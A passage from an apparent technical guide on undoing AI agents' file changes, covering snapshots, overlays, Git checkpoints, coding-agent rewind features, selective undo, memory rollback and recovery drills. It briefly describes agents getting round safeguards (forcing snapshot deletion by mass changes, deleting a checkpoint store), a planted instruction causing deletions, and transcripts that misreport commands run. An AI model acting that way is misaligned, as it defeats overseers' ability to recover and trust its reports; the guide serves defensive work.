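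An agent can make this calculation too low by changing far more data than usual. If it rewrites every file on the volume, the snapshots need up to another 1 TB at once. Windows deletes its oldest snapshots when they reach their space limit, so an agent that isn't allowed to delete snapshots could still cause their deletion by changing enough data. An alert for a sudden rise in snapshot storage would warn the administrator of this, and might also reveal the damage to the files.

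### The work lost by restoring an hourly snapshot

Restoring a whole volume removes the agent's changes and everyone else's work since the snapshot. Suppose the server takes snapshots on the hour and 20 people are working on the volume. Ana's agent starts at 14:02, and the administrator restores the 14:00 snapshot at 16:00. Each person loses two hours of work, 40 hours in all, including Ben's five edits and three new files.

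More generally, the loss is:

people × (age of the snapshot when the damage occurs + time until the restore)

If snapshots are hourly and the damage happens at a random moment, the latest good snapshot is 30 minutes old on average. The estimates in the table are high because they are based on all 20 people working continuously on files on the volume.

| Snapshot interval | Time until the restore | Average loss |
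|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 20 × 2.5 = 50 hours |
| 15 minutes | 2 hours | 20 × 2.125 = 42.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 20 × 0.67 = about 13 hours |

Taking snapshots four times as often reduces the lost work by 15%, while noticing the damage sooner reduces it much more. Copying only the missing files out of the snapshot is usually better still, because it loses only the edits made to those files between the snapshot and the deletion, which were a few minutes apart in Ana's case.

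### Holding the agent's changes in a separate layer

Another approach is to let the agent work on what looks like the real folder while its changes go somewhere else. Linux can do this with OverlayFS, which combines a lower folder containing the original files with an upper folder for changes. The agent works in a merged view of the two:

```
mount -t overlay overlay \
  -o lowerdir=/srv/snap/drafts,upperdir=/srv/agent/upper,workdir=/srv/agent/work \
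  /srv/agent/view
```

OverlayFS also needs an empty work folder for its own operations. Suppose the agent edits "plan.docx", deletes "budget-draft.docx" and leaves "notes.docx" alone. The upper folder then contains two entries:

```
-rw-r--r--  agent-tidy  team  48210  plan.docx
c---------  root        root   0, 0  budget-draft.docx
```

When the agent first opened "plan.docx" for writing, OverlayFS copied the whole file to the upper folder, and the edit changed only that copy. The other entry is a whiteout, a special file that hides the original from the merged view. The "c" and the numbers "0, 0" identify it. The lower folder still contains all three original files.

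A move within the folder produces a copy under the new name and a whiteout under the old one. Ana's clean-up would therefore leave 60 copies and 400 whiteouts in the upper folder, and the shared folder would be unchanged. She could review these entries before accepting the changes. To discard the changes, the harness unmounts the view and deletes the upper folder. OverlayFS has no command to accept them, so the harness has to copy the new files into the shared folder and delete each file that has a whiteout.

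Other people should not edit the lower folder while the overlay is in use, because the Linux kernel does not define what happens if they do. On a shared drive, using a read-only snapshot as the lower folder is safer. Ben can then keep working in the real folder, though someone may have to reconcile his edits with the agent's later. The agent must also not be able to reach the real folder by another path. The Bubblewrap sandbox shown earlier can ensure this if the harness gives the sandbox the merged view in place of the drafts folder.

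Programmers can get a similar separation from a Git worktree, a second working folder connected to the same project history. On 7 August, GitHub (2026) announced an experimental command that creates a worktree and starts a separate conversation with its Copilot agent there. A worktree starts with only the files in the project's Git history, so it suits code better than office documents. It also shares its stored history with the original folder, so damage to that history affects both.

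### A hidden Git store

Some harnesses save checkpoints of the files, and sometimes of the conversation too. One way is to keep a Git store that is separate from any Git history the project already has. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe the steps in their research system:

1. The harness creates a Git store outside the project folder and sets it to record the files inside that folder.
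2. It records every model call and tool call. When the next call begins, it saves the folder's current state as a commit.
3. To restore a state, it compares the folder with the chosen commit. It deletes files that the commit doesn't contain and puts back the commit's versions of the rest.
4. It also returns the conversation to the same point, and adds a note from the agent about what went wrong.

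AgentRewind saves the folder rather than watching particular tools, so it covers changes that a script makes inside the folder as well as those made by the file tool. It does not undo network requests or changes outside the folder. Its commits omit empty folders, most permission settings, and secrets such as the contents of ".env" files. It deletes caches when it restores a state. If the project folder has its own Git history at the top level, AgentRewind leaves that history as it is, including any commits the agent has added or rewritten.

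A store outside the project would probably have survived the deletion of the 48,218 files, but an agent with shell access can usually delete that store too if it runs under the account that owns it. To prevent this, a separate account has to own the store and save the commits.

### Checkpoints in three coding agents

Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, Copilot's command-line version, save checkpoints automatically. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, saves them only if the user turns the feature on. These descriptions are based on the companies' documentation from September 2026 for Claude Code and Copilot CLI, and from November 2026 for Hermes.

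| | Claude Code | Copilot CLI | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it saves | Before each user prompt | For each prompt, as Copilot changes files | Before file-tool edits and listed shell commands, at most once per folder per turn |
| Changes through shell commands | Not covered | Unclear | Covered if a listed command or an earlier edit triggered a save |
| Files that Git doesn't track | Covered if the file tools edit them | Covered if Copilot changes them | Generally covered, but not in nested Git projects |
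| Files outside the project | Not specified | Works in any folder, but files outside the session's folder not specified | Can save other project folders, but never the whole home folder |
| Main size limits | None stated | 10 MB per file, 500 changed files per turn | 10 MB per file, 50,000 files per folder, 500 MB in total |
| How long copies last | Latest 100 checkpoints, about 30 days | Not specified | 20 checkpoints per project, removed after 7 days without use |

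Anthropic states that Claude Code saves copies only when the agent uses its file-editing tools, so a rewind can't restore a file that the agent deleted with "rm". A rewind also leaves out most sub-agents' edits and skips files that are links. Anthropic advises users to keep using Git for permanent history. Companies that build their own agents with Anthropic's development kit face a similar limitation and must also turn checkpoints on. According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, from May 2026, a rewind in the kit restores files but leaves the conversation unchanged.

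GitHub changed how Copilot CLI rewinds changes in August. In June, rewinding required a Git project with at least one commit and returned the whole workspace to its earlier state. GitHub warned that this also reverted people's own edits and the effects of shell commands, that it deleted any files created since, and that users could not undo a rewind. The newer version works without Git, restores only files that Copilot changed, and skips those that someone has edited since.

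GitHub refers to "the files Copilot changed", but it isn't clear whether the newer version covers files changed by a shell command. The same documentation still includes the June warning about reverting the whole workspace, which contradicts the description of the new design. An administrator can test this by having Copilot delete an unimportant file with a script, then rewinding to see whether the file is restored.

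Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* lists the commands that trigger a save in Hermes, including "rm", "mv" and "git reset". The list doesn't include commands such as "python3 clean.py". If a save fails, the agent can still make its change, and if Git isn't installed, Hermes turns checkpoints off without interrupting the user. Hermes takes no checkpoints when its commands run in a container such as Docker, so a user who adds a container for safety loses the ability to roll back.

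If Claude Code had done Ana's clean-up, its rewind would probably restore none of the files, because a script deleted some and a sub-agent moved others. If Copilot CLI had done it, the 400 changes would be within the limit of 500 files, but nobody could count on recovering the deleted files until GitHub clarifies its documentation or someone tests whether recovery works.

Hermes might have saved the drafts by luck. If the sub-agent used the file tool to write clean.py in the drafts folder, that edit would trigger a checkpoint of the folder before the script ran. But if the folder holds 12 GB of files, the checkpoint store would be far over its 500 MB limit. Nous Research states that Hermes then drops the oldest checkpoints but keeps at least one per project, so the next checkpoint could replace the one containing the drafts. The ordinary rollback command also skips files that Hermes was not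 the last to write, so Ana would need the full version, which overwrites other people's edits too.

Some of these products save only the edits made by their own harness. They can undo those edits without affecting other people's work, but they may miss changes made by scripts the harness runs. Others save the whole folder, which captures the scripts' changes, but restoring the whole folder reverts everyone's work. It is best to save the whole folder and use the audit log to choose what to restore.

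### Tests of rewinding

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. They found more work on accumulating and retrieving this information than on governing or recovering it, and called rollback "the rarest capability". Their subject includes agents' memories, permissions and unfinished tasks as well as files, and they don't claim to have covered every relevant work.

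Zhuang and colleagues tested whether rewinding helps agents finish their work. They built 82 long engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order. When an agent submitted its work, a program checked the requirements and described the first one it had failed. The agent could try again until it failed the same requirement five times in a row. The researchers ran four methods three times with each of two models:

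| Method | GPT-5.4, tasks completed | GPT-5.4 mini, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart from the beginning, with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Have a small model review every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Exact copies mattered in one task, where an agent had to repair a program for reading astronomical images and preserve six deliberately damaged test images. A wrong setting made the agent's catalogue program overwrite the six files with valid images. When the agent continued without rewinding, it produced new damaged files, which the repaired program correctly rejected, but their contents didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the step before the mistake, kept its repairs and completed the task.

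Restoring the files also mattered more than restoring the conversation. When the researchers rewound only the conversation, it no longer matched the files on disk, and GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% when it continued without rewinding. Claude Code and Copilot CLI both offer a conversation-only rewind, and a user who chooses it should tell the agent what has changed in the files.

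The large improvement comes from a benchmark that the same researchers designed around work with steps that are hard to undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks, agents completed 83.1% with AgentRewind and 78.7% by carrying on, a difference of about four tasks. The agents also learned from the checking program that something was wrong. Ana's agent had no such check and would probably have reported success, so it would have had no reason to rewind. The study therefore supports saving the state of the files, but it doesn't show that agents can notice damage on their own.

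Rewinding files can also leave running programs in the wrong state. For example, a server that the agent started may still have settings from before the rewind in memory. Zhuang and colleagues mention DeltaBox (Dong and colleagues, 2026), which returns both the files and the running processes of an agent's sandbox to an earlier state, in milliseconds according to its title. That speed would make a checkpoint before every command practical, but only for work inside the sandbox. In Zhuang and colleagues' view, such systems provide a way to go back but still need something to decide when to do so and what the agent should remember.

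### Backups that the agent can't delete

All the methods above can fail if the agent obtains an administrator's credentials or someone deletes the whole volume. A protected backup is a copy on another system, under an account that neither the agent nor its user can access. It is safer for the backup server to log in and collect the files than for Ana's computer to send them, because collecting them this way means her computer needs no credential for the backup. The account the server logs in with should be able to read the shared folder but not change it.

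Some storage services can also lock a copy until a set date. In the strictest mode of Amazon S3's Object Lock, even the account's owner cannot delete a locked version early. This protects the copy from agents, attackers and careless administrators, but it also prevents the company from erasing personal data in the backup when it is required to.

A company must keep backups for longer than a loss might go unnoticed. If it keeps daily backups for 30 days and someone opens a file only once a year, an agent's deletion of that file in January may be permanent by March. Also keeping one backup a month for a year or more prevents many of these losses at little cost, though changes made between monthly backups can't be recovered once the daily ones expire.

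Rubrik, which sells backup software, announced Agent Rewind in August 2025. It is unrelated to the research system with almost the same name. Rubrik claims that the product links an agent's actions to the resulting changes and can reverse those changes using its backups. A buyer should test this claim by asking for a trial in which an agent deletes files through a script while other people keep editing. The trial should show which files the product links to the agent and whether the restore preserves everyone else's work.

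### Choosing by type of file store

Each store needs a recent copy for repairing ordinary mistakes and a protected copy elsewhere in case the whole volume is lost, because no single method covers both.

| File store | Before or during a run | Longer protection | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in Git | A separate worktree, with harness checkpoints for quick reversals | A copy on a server where the agent can't rewrite history | Files that Git ignores or has never recorded |
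| Documents on a laptop | A copy of the folder or an overlay for the agent to work in | Backup to another system | Whether scripts bypass the recycle bin |
| Company file server | A snapshot named after the run, plus hourly snapshots | Daily backup under another account | Whether the agent can delete snapshots or fill their space |
| SharePoint, OneDrive or Google Drive | Version history and the recycle bin | Separate backup if files must last longer | Rights to delete versions or empty the bin |
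| Amazon S3 | Versioning, turned on beforehand | Locked copies, preferably in another account | Rights to delete individual versions |
| Database | The database's own backup and change log | Backup under another account | Whether a trial restore gives a working database |

For Ana's shared folder on the Linux server, a snapshot at the start of the run and a nightly protected backup would be enough to recover all 340 files. An overlay would also give a chance to stop the deletions before they affected her colleagues. The overlay is worth the extra work for large clean-ups, but probably not for a run that adds one summary to the folder.

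## Undoing an agent's changes without losing later work

The administrator now has a list of the 400 changes that run 0417 made and a snapshot of the folder from just before the run. Restoring the whole folder to that snapshot would be quickest, but it would also remove everything Ben and his colleagues have done since 14:02. Selective undo reverses only the agent's changes and keeps other people's later work.

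### Working backwards through the changes

Software can reverse a change without help if the file is still exactly as the agent left it.

1. Keep the agent stopped and make the folder read-only for everyone else. Otherwise Ben could save a file just after the software has checked it, and the undo would overwrite his changes.
2. Take a snapshot of the folder in its present, damaged state, in case the undo goes wrong.
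3. List the run's changes, newest first.
4. For each change, compare the file's present path and hash with those the agent left. After a deletion there should be no file, so the software checks that the name is still unused.
5. If they match, restore the earlier state.
6. If they don't match, merge the changes or ask a person.
7. Record the result for each file, and compare the restored files with the hashes from before the run.

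The order of reversal matters when changes build on each other. Suppose an agent moves "plan.docx" to an archive and then writes a new "plan.docx". If the software reverses the move first, the old file overwrites the new one. If it starts with the most recent change, it removes the new file first, so the name is free when it moves the old file back.

Checking every change, rather than only the latest one to each file, protects work done in the middle of a run. Suppose the agent edits a report, Ben corrects it, and the agent edits it again. The file's current hash matches the agent's last edit, so a single check would let the software restore the original and lose Ben's correction. If the software instead checks each change in turn, starting with the latest, it reverses the agent's second edit and arrives at Ben's version. That version doesn't match what the agent left after its first edit,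 so the software stops there and either merges the changes or asks what to do.

| What the agent did | Check before undoing | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a file | No file has the old name now | Copy the file back from the snapshot |
| Moved a file | The hash is unchanged and the old name is free | Move the present file back |
| Edited a file | The hash is the one the agent left | Restore the earlier contents |
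| Created a file | The hash is the one the agent left | Move the file to a holding folder and delete it later |
| Changed who may open a file | The permissions are as the agent left them | Restore the old permissions and find out who opened the file meanwhile |

### The result for Ana and Ben

In the shared folder, the checks give these results:

| Changes | What the software finds | What happens |
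|---|---|---|
| 337 deletions | The old names are unused | It copies the files back |
| 55 moves | The hashes match and the old names are free | It moves the files back |
| 3 deletions | Ben's new files have the old names | Ben decides |
| 5 moves | Ben has edited the files | Ben decides |

The software can therefore reverse 392 of the 400 changes, or 98%, without help. For the three reused names, the administrator can restore each old file under a slightly different name beside Ben's new one. Ben may have created the new files because he couldn't find the old ones, and only he knows which text he wants to keep.

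The agent moved the five files Ben edited but did not change their text, so moving the current files back keeps his edits. The administrator should still ask Ben first, because he found the files in the new location and may have sent colleagues links to them there. Copying the five files from the snapshot would be a mistake, since it would leave an old version of each file in one place and an edited version in another.

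Afterwards the folder contains 12,003 files, the original 12,000 and Ben's three. Restoring the whole folder would have looked successful, because it would have left 12,000 files that all matched the hashes recorded at the start of the run. But it would have removed Ben's five edits and three new files, along with any other work done in the folder since 14:02. If the administrator had restored the folder by copying files, the snapshot of the damaged state would still contain this work. ZFS's rollback command would have required him to delete every snapshot newer than the one he was restoring, including that one.

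### Three-way merging

Suppose an agent changes the budget in a plain-text note, and Ben changes the meeting date before anyone notices the agent's edit. Undoing that edit should restore the old budget and keep Ben's new date.

| Line | Before the agent | As the agent left it | Now | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meeting: Monday | Meeting: Monday | Meeting: Tuesday | Meeting: Tuesday |
| 2 | Room: 4 | Room: 4 | Room: 4 | Room: 4 |
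| 3 | Budget: 900 | Budget: 9000 | Budget: 9000 | Budget: 900 |

Three-way merging compares the agent's version with each of the other two. Between the agent's version and the earlier one, only line 3 differs, which is the change to reverse. Between the agent's version and the present one, only line 1 differs, which is the change to keep. The changes are on separate lines, so the software applies both. Git has a command for this:

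```
git merge-file -p now.txt agent.txt before.txt
```

If the software had only the earlier and present versions, it would find differences on lines 1 and 3 but could not determine which the agent had made. A copy from before the agent's edit is therefore enough to restore a file, but merging also requires the version the agent left, so the harness needs to save both.

If Ben had changed the budget to 9500, his edit and the agent's would be on the same line, and the software would report a conflict for someone to resolve. A merge can also finish without a conflict and still produce a wrong result. If Ben had instead added a line at the top of the note dividing the 9000 among ten people at 900 each, the merge would restore the total to 900 but keep his figure of 900 per person.

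Merging by lines also doesn't work on Word documents or Excel spreadsheets, because these files are compressed archives. Word can compare and combine two versions of a document, but someone has to review the result. A person will therefore have to review more of the later edits in an ordinary office folder than in a folder of code.

### Experiments with files, Git and databases

Waghmare and Sufi, whose five classes of reversibility appeared earlier, tested these ways of undoing an edit. They made four small text files with different characters and line endings. In each trial an agent's tool edited a file, and in some trials another edit followed. They then tried to undo the first edit by restoring the whole file, restoring it only if nobody had changed it since, or merging.

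| Later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restored, 4 of 4 | Restored, 4 of 4 | Restored, 4 of 4 |
| In a separate paragraph | Later work erased, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit removed and later work kept, 4 of 4 |
| On the same line | Later work erased, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 |

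In all eight trials where the file contained later work, restoring the whole file erased that work. Merging automatically undid the agent's changes and kept the later work in four of these trials, and left the file unchanged in the other four. In further trials, the copy of the original file was unavailable, and the software never applied the agent's edit.

The results for Git were more mixed. The usual way to undo a commit is a soft reset, which moves the project's history back one step and leaves the files as they are. This worked for an ordinary commit. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset kept the files but did not restore the markers that show a merge is in progress. Committing again would then create an ordinary commit, and the history would no longer show that the two lines had been merged.

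The reset also failed when a colleague had committed after the agent. Going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on disk. A check on the latest commit prevented this by refusing the reset. Waghmare and Sufi's recovery tests used reset, but Git's revert command suits this situation better because it adds a commit that reverses a chosen older one and leaves the rest of the history intact.

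They also tested SQLite, a small database program. Deleting a table that the agent had created normally returned the database to its earlier state. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite left behind an empty internal table, which is harmless in most uses but made the restoration inexact. The result was worse when someone had added a row to the agent's table. Deleting the table erased that row too, and the database then looked just as it had before the agent acted, much as Ana's folder would after a full restore.

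Changing a value in a database was safest to undo with a conditional command. If an agent has changed a budget from 900 to 9000, the reversal could look like this:

```sql
UPDATE budgets SET amount = 900
WHERE id = 7 AND amount = 9000;
```

If someone has since corrected the amount to 950, the condition fails and the database changes nothing. In the experiments, this kind of command restored the agent's row when other rows had changed and preserved the later value when the same row had changed. SQLite's rollback command could not undo the agent's updates, because the tool committed each one before returning its result.

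Agents that work in a browser can also destroy text that was never saved to a file. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a tab and reopened it through the browser, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich editor (one with formatting buttons) was lost in all three.

For all these tests, the researchers chose tiny artificial examples to probe particular claims, with two versions of each Git and SQLite case. The tests show that a method can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real office. The researchers also made sure nobody wrote to a file during a restoration, so the tests don't show what happens if a colleague saves during one.

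### Faults in undo buttons

Many people will try the undo button in their agent's window before they call an administrator. Users of Cursor, the code editor from the PocketOS case, have reported that it sometimes makes things worse.

One cause is disagreement about what "undo" means. After an agent creates a file and edits it three times, a user may want to reverse only the last edit. In *Reverting Changes is Complelty Broken* (2026), a support thread about version 2.5.17, Cursor explained that such a file's original state counts as not existing, so undo deletes it. The company called this "by design" but confusing. In another thread, *Undo deletes file created by Agent after multiple edits*, it had described the same behaviour as a known bug and promised a fix in the next update of version 2.5. There is no known announcement that the fix was released.

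Cursor treats the deletion of files that existed before the session as a separate bug. The user who wrote *Clicking undo after agent finishes work deletes the file* reported that it happened on both attempts in one day. In *Critical Data Loss Bug*, which concerns projects on a remote computer, Cursor acknowledged that undo could reach into the history of the agent's session. It advised users to commit their work to Git frequently until it had a fix. The same user replied that undo also deleted files that Git did not track, which commits would not protect.

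Other reports describe an undo that does too little. In *"Undo all" does not bring back deleted files* (2025), a user asked the agent to delete a file, clicked "Undo all" and found the file still missing. In *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history* (2025), a user could not reverse a restoration, although the dialog had read "you can always undo this later". In *Undoing changes and file state*, Cursor described a fault after which the agent's information about the files no longer matched the disk. An agent with outdated information may base its next edit on text that is no longer there.

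Google's coding agent Antigravity has drawn similar complaints. A user's *Bug Report* states that when the user returned to an earlier point in the conversation, Antigravity offered to delete files the agent had changed after that point instead of restoring their earlier contents. _Z11, in *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, reported that after a script emptied the files, undo had no effect and displayed no error. The person who replied on Google's forum could not reproduce the problem and asked for details. No fix for either complaint is known.

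These are individual users' accounts, several without steps that reliably reproduce the fault, and they don't show how often undo works correctly. Cursor has confirmed some of the faults in its replies. Even if undo rarely fails, copying the whole project folder somewhere else before clicking it, including the files that Git doesn't track, is an easy precaution.

### When someone has already used a bad file

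Restoring a file does not correct work based on it. If an agent enters a wrong figure in a budget at 14:05 and Ben copies it into a report at 15:00, the report will still be wrong after the budget is restored. Another agent may have read the same budget and repeated the figure in 20 documents. To find all these copies, the administrator has to trace which people and agents read the damaged file, and then what they wrote.

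*The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes Linux software that undid the damage from a break-in or an administrator's mistake without losing later work. Like BackTracker, Taser followed a log backwards from a suspicious file to the source of the damage, which an administrator then confirmed. Taser then went forwards through the log, marking as tainted any process that read a damaged file and any files that process wrote afterwards.

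Taser left untainted files alone. For a tainted file, it took the contents from a snapshot and replayed the legitimate changes up to the first tainted one. It marked later legitimate edits to the contents as a conflict for a person to resolve. It handled a file's name separately from its contents, and the same separation lets the administrator move Ben's five files back without losing his edits. If somebody had reused the name of a deleted file, as Ben did three times, Taser restored the old file with a version number added to its name.

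Strict rules for what counts as tainted led to the dependency explosion described earlier, while looser rules ignored some links and could miss real damage. The researchers tested several sets of rules on six staged incidents (four attacks and two mistakes by administrators) while simulated visitors used a photo website on the same computer.

| Method | Legitimate changes reverted, one day later | Legitimate changes reverted, one week later | Harmful changes missed |
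|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot from just before the incident | 633 to 1,877 | 2,557 to 5,338 | None |
| Taser, strictest rules tested | 0 to 11 | 0 to 11 | None |
| Taser, loosest rules | 0 | 0 | Up to 2 |

Selective recovery clearly beat the snapshot, and its advantage grew with time. The figures for the strict rules are too favorable, though, because the researchers excluded certain shared files from the tracing and chose some of these after seeing the results. In one incident the attacker had changed the password file, which every later login read, so Taser would have reverted everyone's work if the researchers had not added that file to the exceptions. In another, tracing each web-server process as a single unit instead of dividing it by visitor raised the number of wrongly reverted changes from 11 to 415 after a day.

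*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes a different approach, used in a system called Retro. Retro removed the harmful action from the recorded history, restored the files the action had changed, and reran the legitimate programs that had used those files. If Ben had produced his report by running a program on the budget, Retro could have rerun that program on the corrected budget to produce a corrected report.

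To save time, Retro reran a program only if its input had changed. If an attacker had added an account to the password file, for example, Retro did not need to repeat Alice's login as long as her own entry was unchanged. Retro repaired all ten incidents in the researchers' tests, including Taser's six. Of the ten, six needed no help from a person, two needed someone to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to redo work by hand.

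The overhead was high. With a single processor core, a website for submitting conference papers ran 35% slower and produced 4 GB of logs a day. Heavier workloads ran 89% to 127% slower and produced 100 to 150 GB. A spare core removed almost all of the slowdown for the conference site.

Retro's method also works poorly for agents for another reason. It stopped and asked a person whenever a repeated program needed an answer from the outside world, which would happen at every step for most agents because they rely on a model on someone else's servers. The model may also answer differently the second time, so if a second agent has used the bad budget, repeating its task amounts to a new run that has to be checked for new mistakes. A more realistic approach is to use the log to list every file that may contain the wrong figure and have people or agents check each one.

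### What the agent remembers

An agent that keeps notes between sessions may have saved the rule that caused the damage. Suppose tidy-worker-2 wrote in its memory that "old drafts" means every file with "draft" in its name. The administrator restores all 340 files, Ana asks for another clean-up a month later, and the agent deletes them again. A planted instruction can also survive in the agent's memory after someone deletes the document it came from.

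The bad rule may have spread within the agent's own records. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback should cover the original memory and everything made from it, such as summaries, search indexes, workflow rules, saved skills and cached plans. The studies it draws on show that text planted in an agent's memory can keep influencing the agent or take effect after a delay, but they don't test whether removing all of this would be enough.

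A system described in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) comes closest to Taser and Retro for agents. It works in five steps:

1. It builds a graph connecting the agent's memories to the claims, plans and actions that used them.
2. Starting from a memory that somebody has identified as faulty, it finds everything that may have depended on it.
3. It keeps any result that trusted evidence supports independently.
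4. It makes a plan for rolling back the rest.
5. It repeats only the affected steps that matter for the final answer.

The system repairs the agent's memory and its record of the task, but it cannot reverse effects outside them. Repair also has to start from the faulty memory, so for Ana's folder the administrator would first have to find the rule about the word "draft".

Few systems offer even this much. Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed. That count covers reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. The last of these was rarer still, though it matters most after real damage.

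Restoring a project's files and an agent's memory to different moments can create a new danger, even when each part of the restoration works correctly. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds malicious code in a project, removes it and notes that the project has passed its check. If someone then restores the files from before the clean-up but leaves the agent's notes, the agent may release the malicious version as verified. After an undo, the harness should therefore tell the agent which files have changed and discard the results of earlier checks on them.

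Before Ana's agent regains access to the real folder, the administrator can give it the same request in a copy of the folder and ask it to list the files it would delete. If the list again includes every file with "draft" in its name, some record still contains the old rule.

### Effects that nobody can reverse

If the agent had emailed one of the drafts to a customer, restoring the folder would not affect the customer's copy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences rather than by the command it reverses, because reverting a file does not retract a published release and cancelling a tool call does not remove copied data.

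- A disclosure is permanent once someone has read or copied the information. The administrator can withdraw a shared link and check who opened it. If the file contained a password, he can replace the password, which makes the old one useless but doesn't make it secret again.
- A sent message stays sent. Some mail systems can recall a message within the same organisation, but a recall may arrive after the recipient has read it.
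- A settled payment can be repaid only if the recipient or a bank cooperates, and the refund is a second transaction that leaves the first in the records.

Other effects depend on who acted in the meantime. If a colleague couldn't find the missing drafts and told a client that a proposal did not exist, someone has to call the client to correct that.

### Compensation

When an action cannot be reversed exactly, a further action may compensate for its effect, as a refund does. Database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem developed this idea in 1987 for transactions too long to hold open. In their "saga" pattern, each step has a compensating step, and if the process fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

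Suppose an agent organises an office event. It reserves a room, orders food and sends 30 invitations. Ana then notices that the date is wrong. The agent would first send the guests a correction, then cancel the food and finally the room. The office might lose a deposit, and 30 people would get an extra email. The result is acceptable, but it doesn't fully restore the state before the mistake.

SagaLLM, which Chang and Geng presented in 2025, applies the pattern to AI agents. According to Kang and colleagues, it uses a model to write the compensating actions when it plans the work, and calls them in reverse order if a step fails. Kang and colleagues also describe STRATUS, which has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of the actions taken so far. Planning the compensating actions beforehand lets a person inspect them. But a model may propose a cancellation that the service doesn't accept,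 and a compensating action can do damage of its own. Compensating actions need the same permissions, approval and log entries as any other action.

Undoing an agent's changes also requires tools that support compensating actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as a return to a checkpoint plus compensation for effects that have already happened, and notes that this demands a lot of the surrounding software. For example, an agent cannot cancel a booking if the booking service has no way to cancel.

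How much to undo is a separate decision. Zhai and colleagues studied users who change their instructions while an agent is working. Their software looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and can't be exactly reversed. It keeps everything before that point, reverses or compensates for what came after, and continues from there. In tests with simulated tools, starting again wasted 14.6 times as many steps as this method and produced results of about the same quality.

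The rule is more wasteful than it sounds, because it also undoes later steps that had nothing to do with the conflict. If the agent booked the wrong hotel and then bought a correct train ticket, the software would cancel both. Zhai and colleagues prove that theirs is the least wasteful place to roll back to, but the proof assumes the agent must return to a single point in its history. Selective undo avoids cancelling unrelated steps by treating each change separately, which is practical for independent files but harder for bookings that depend on each other. Zhai and colleagues seem right in their broader conclusion that the way to reduce these losses is to choose tools with a cancellation option and leave irreversible steps until last, since a better model cannot unsend an email.

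### Restarting can repeat an outside action

Restoring a checkpoint can also cause an agent to repeat actions it took outside its own files. Suppose an agent pays an invoice at step 8 and the computer crashes at step 9. The harness correctly restores every file and message from its step 5 checkpoint, in which the invoice is still unpaid, but this doesn't reverse the payment at the bank. The agent continues its work and pays the invoice again.

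Many payment services can recognise a repeated request if it carries the same identifier as the first. This prevents duplicate payments when an ordinary program restarts and sends the same request again. A model may write the request differently, with a new identifier or a slightly different amount, and the service would accept it as a new payment. The harness should therefore create the identifier itself, from the run and the invoice.

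The harness also needs to keep a list of outside actions, and to leave that list intact when it restores a checkpoint. According to Waghmare and Sufi, ACRFence, a system by Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what an agent may retry after a restoration. If the agent tries to make a second payment, the harness can use the list to give it the result of the first.

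The crash may also come after the harness sends the payment but before it receives an answer. The list then contains an attempt with no result, so the harness should query the bank to find out whether the payment went through. If the bank offers no automated way to do this, a person should check before the agent tries again.

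## Testing the records and the recovery

The administrator at Ana's company could trace all 400 changes because the audit rule, the harness log and the snapshot had worked. A real company can't assume that its own will work. Someone may have changed a log setting months ago, or an agent may have started changing files in a way the logs don't record. A drill can reveal such faults before a real loss. In the drill, agents change files in a copy of a real folder, and people who don't know what the agents did try to trace the changes and undo them.

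In *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery*, Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (2016) recommend both talking through scenarios and testing working systems. They acknowledge that organisations are tempted to skip the tests because testing can disrupt work, but argue that it is better to discover a fault during a test, when more people and equipment should be available to deal with it. Testing on a copied folder avoids most of the disruption. The guide is older than today's agents, but NIST's website listed no replacement for it in May 2026.

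### Setting up the drill

1. Copy a folder, with its permissions and links, to a test location on the same kind of storage. Give it the same logging, snapshot and retention settings as the original, without improving them.
2. Have agents change files there through the normal harness, using test accounts with the usual rights.
3. Write an answer key with the path, run, sub-agent and hashes for each change, and hide it from the investigators.
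4. Ask colleagues to edit some of the same files afterwards.
5. Give the investigators the names of the changed files in random order. They have to find the run behind each change, then recover the files.
6. Compare the results with the key and find the cause of every miss.

The answer key should come from comparing the folder before and after each run, not from the agent's report. METR's investigation showed that an agent's transcript can contain a different command from the one that ran. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries co-wrote, recommends independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

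Bartock and colleagues suggest having at least one member of each team play the adversary in tabletop exercises and create realistic obstacles. In this drill, the adversary could cause one run to delete files by hiding an instruction in a document. Another run could delete similar files because of a vague request. The investigators should be able to tell which deletion had which cause.

### Five measures

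| Measure | Calculation | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Share attributed | Changes tied to the right run ÷ all changes by agents | Count wrong answers separately from "unknown" |
| Time to attribute | From receiving the file names to identifying the right run | Include changes that nobody traced, as "over the limit" |
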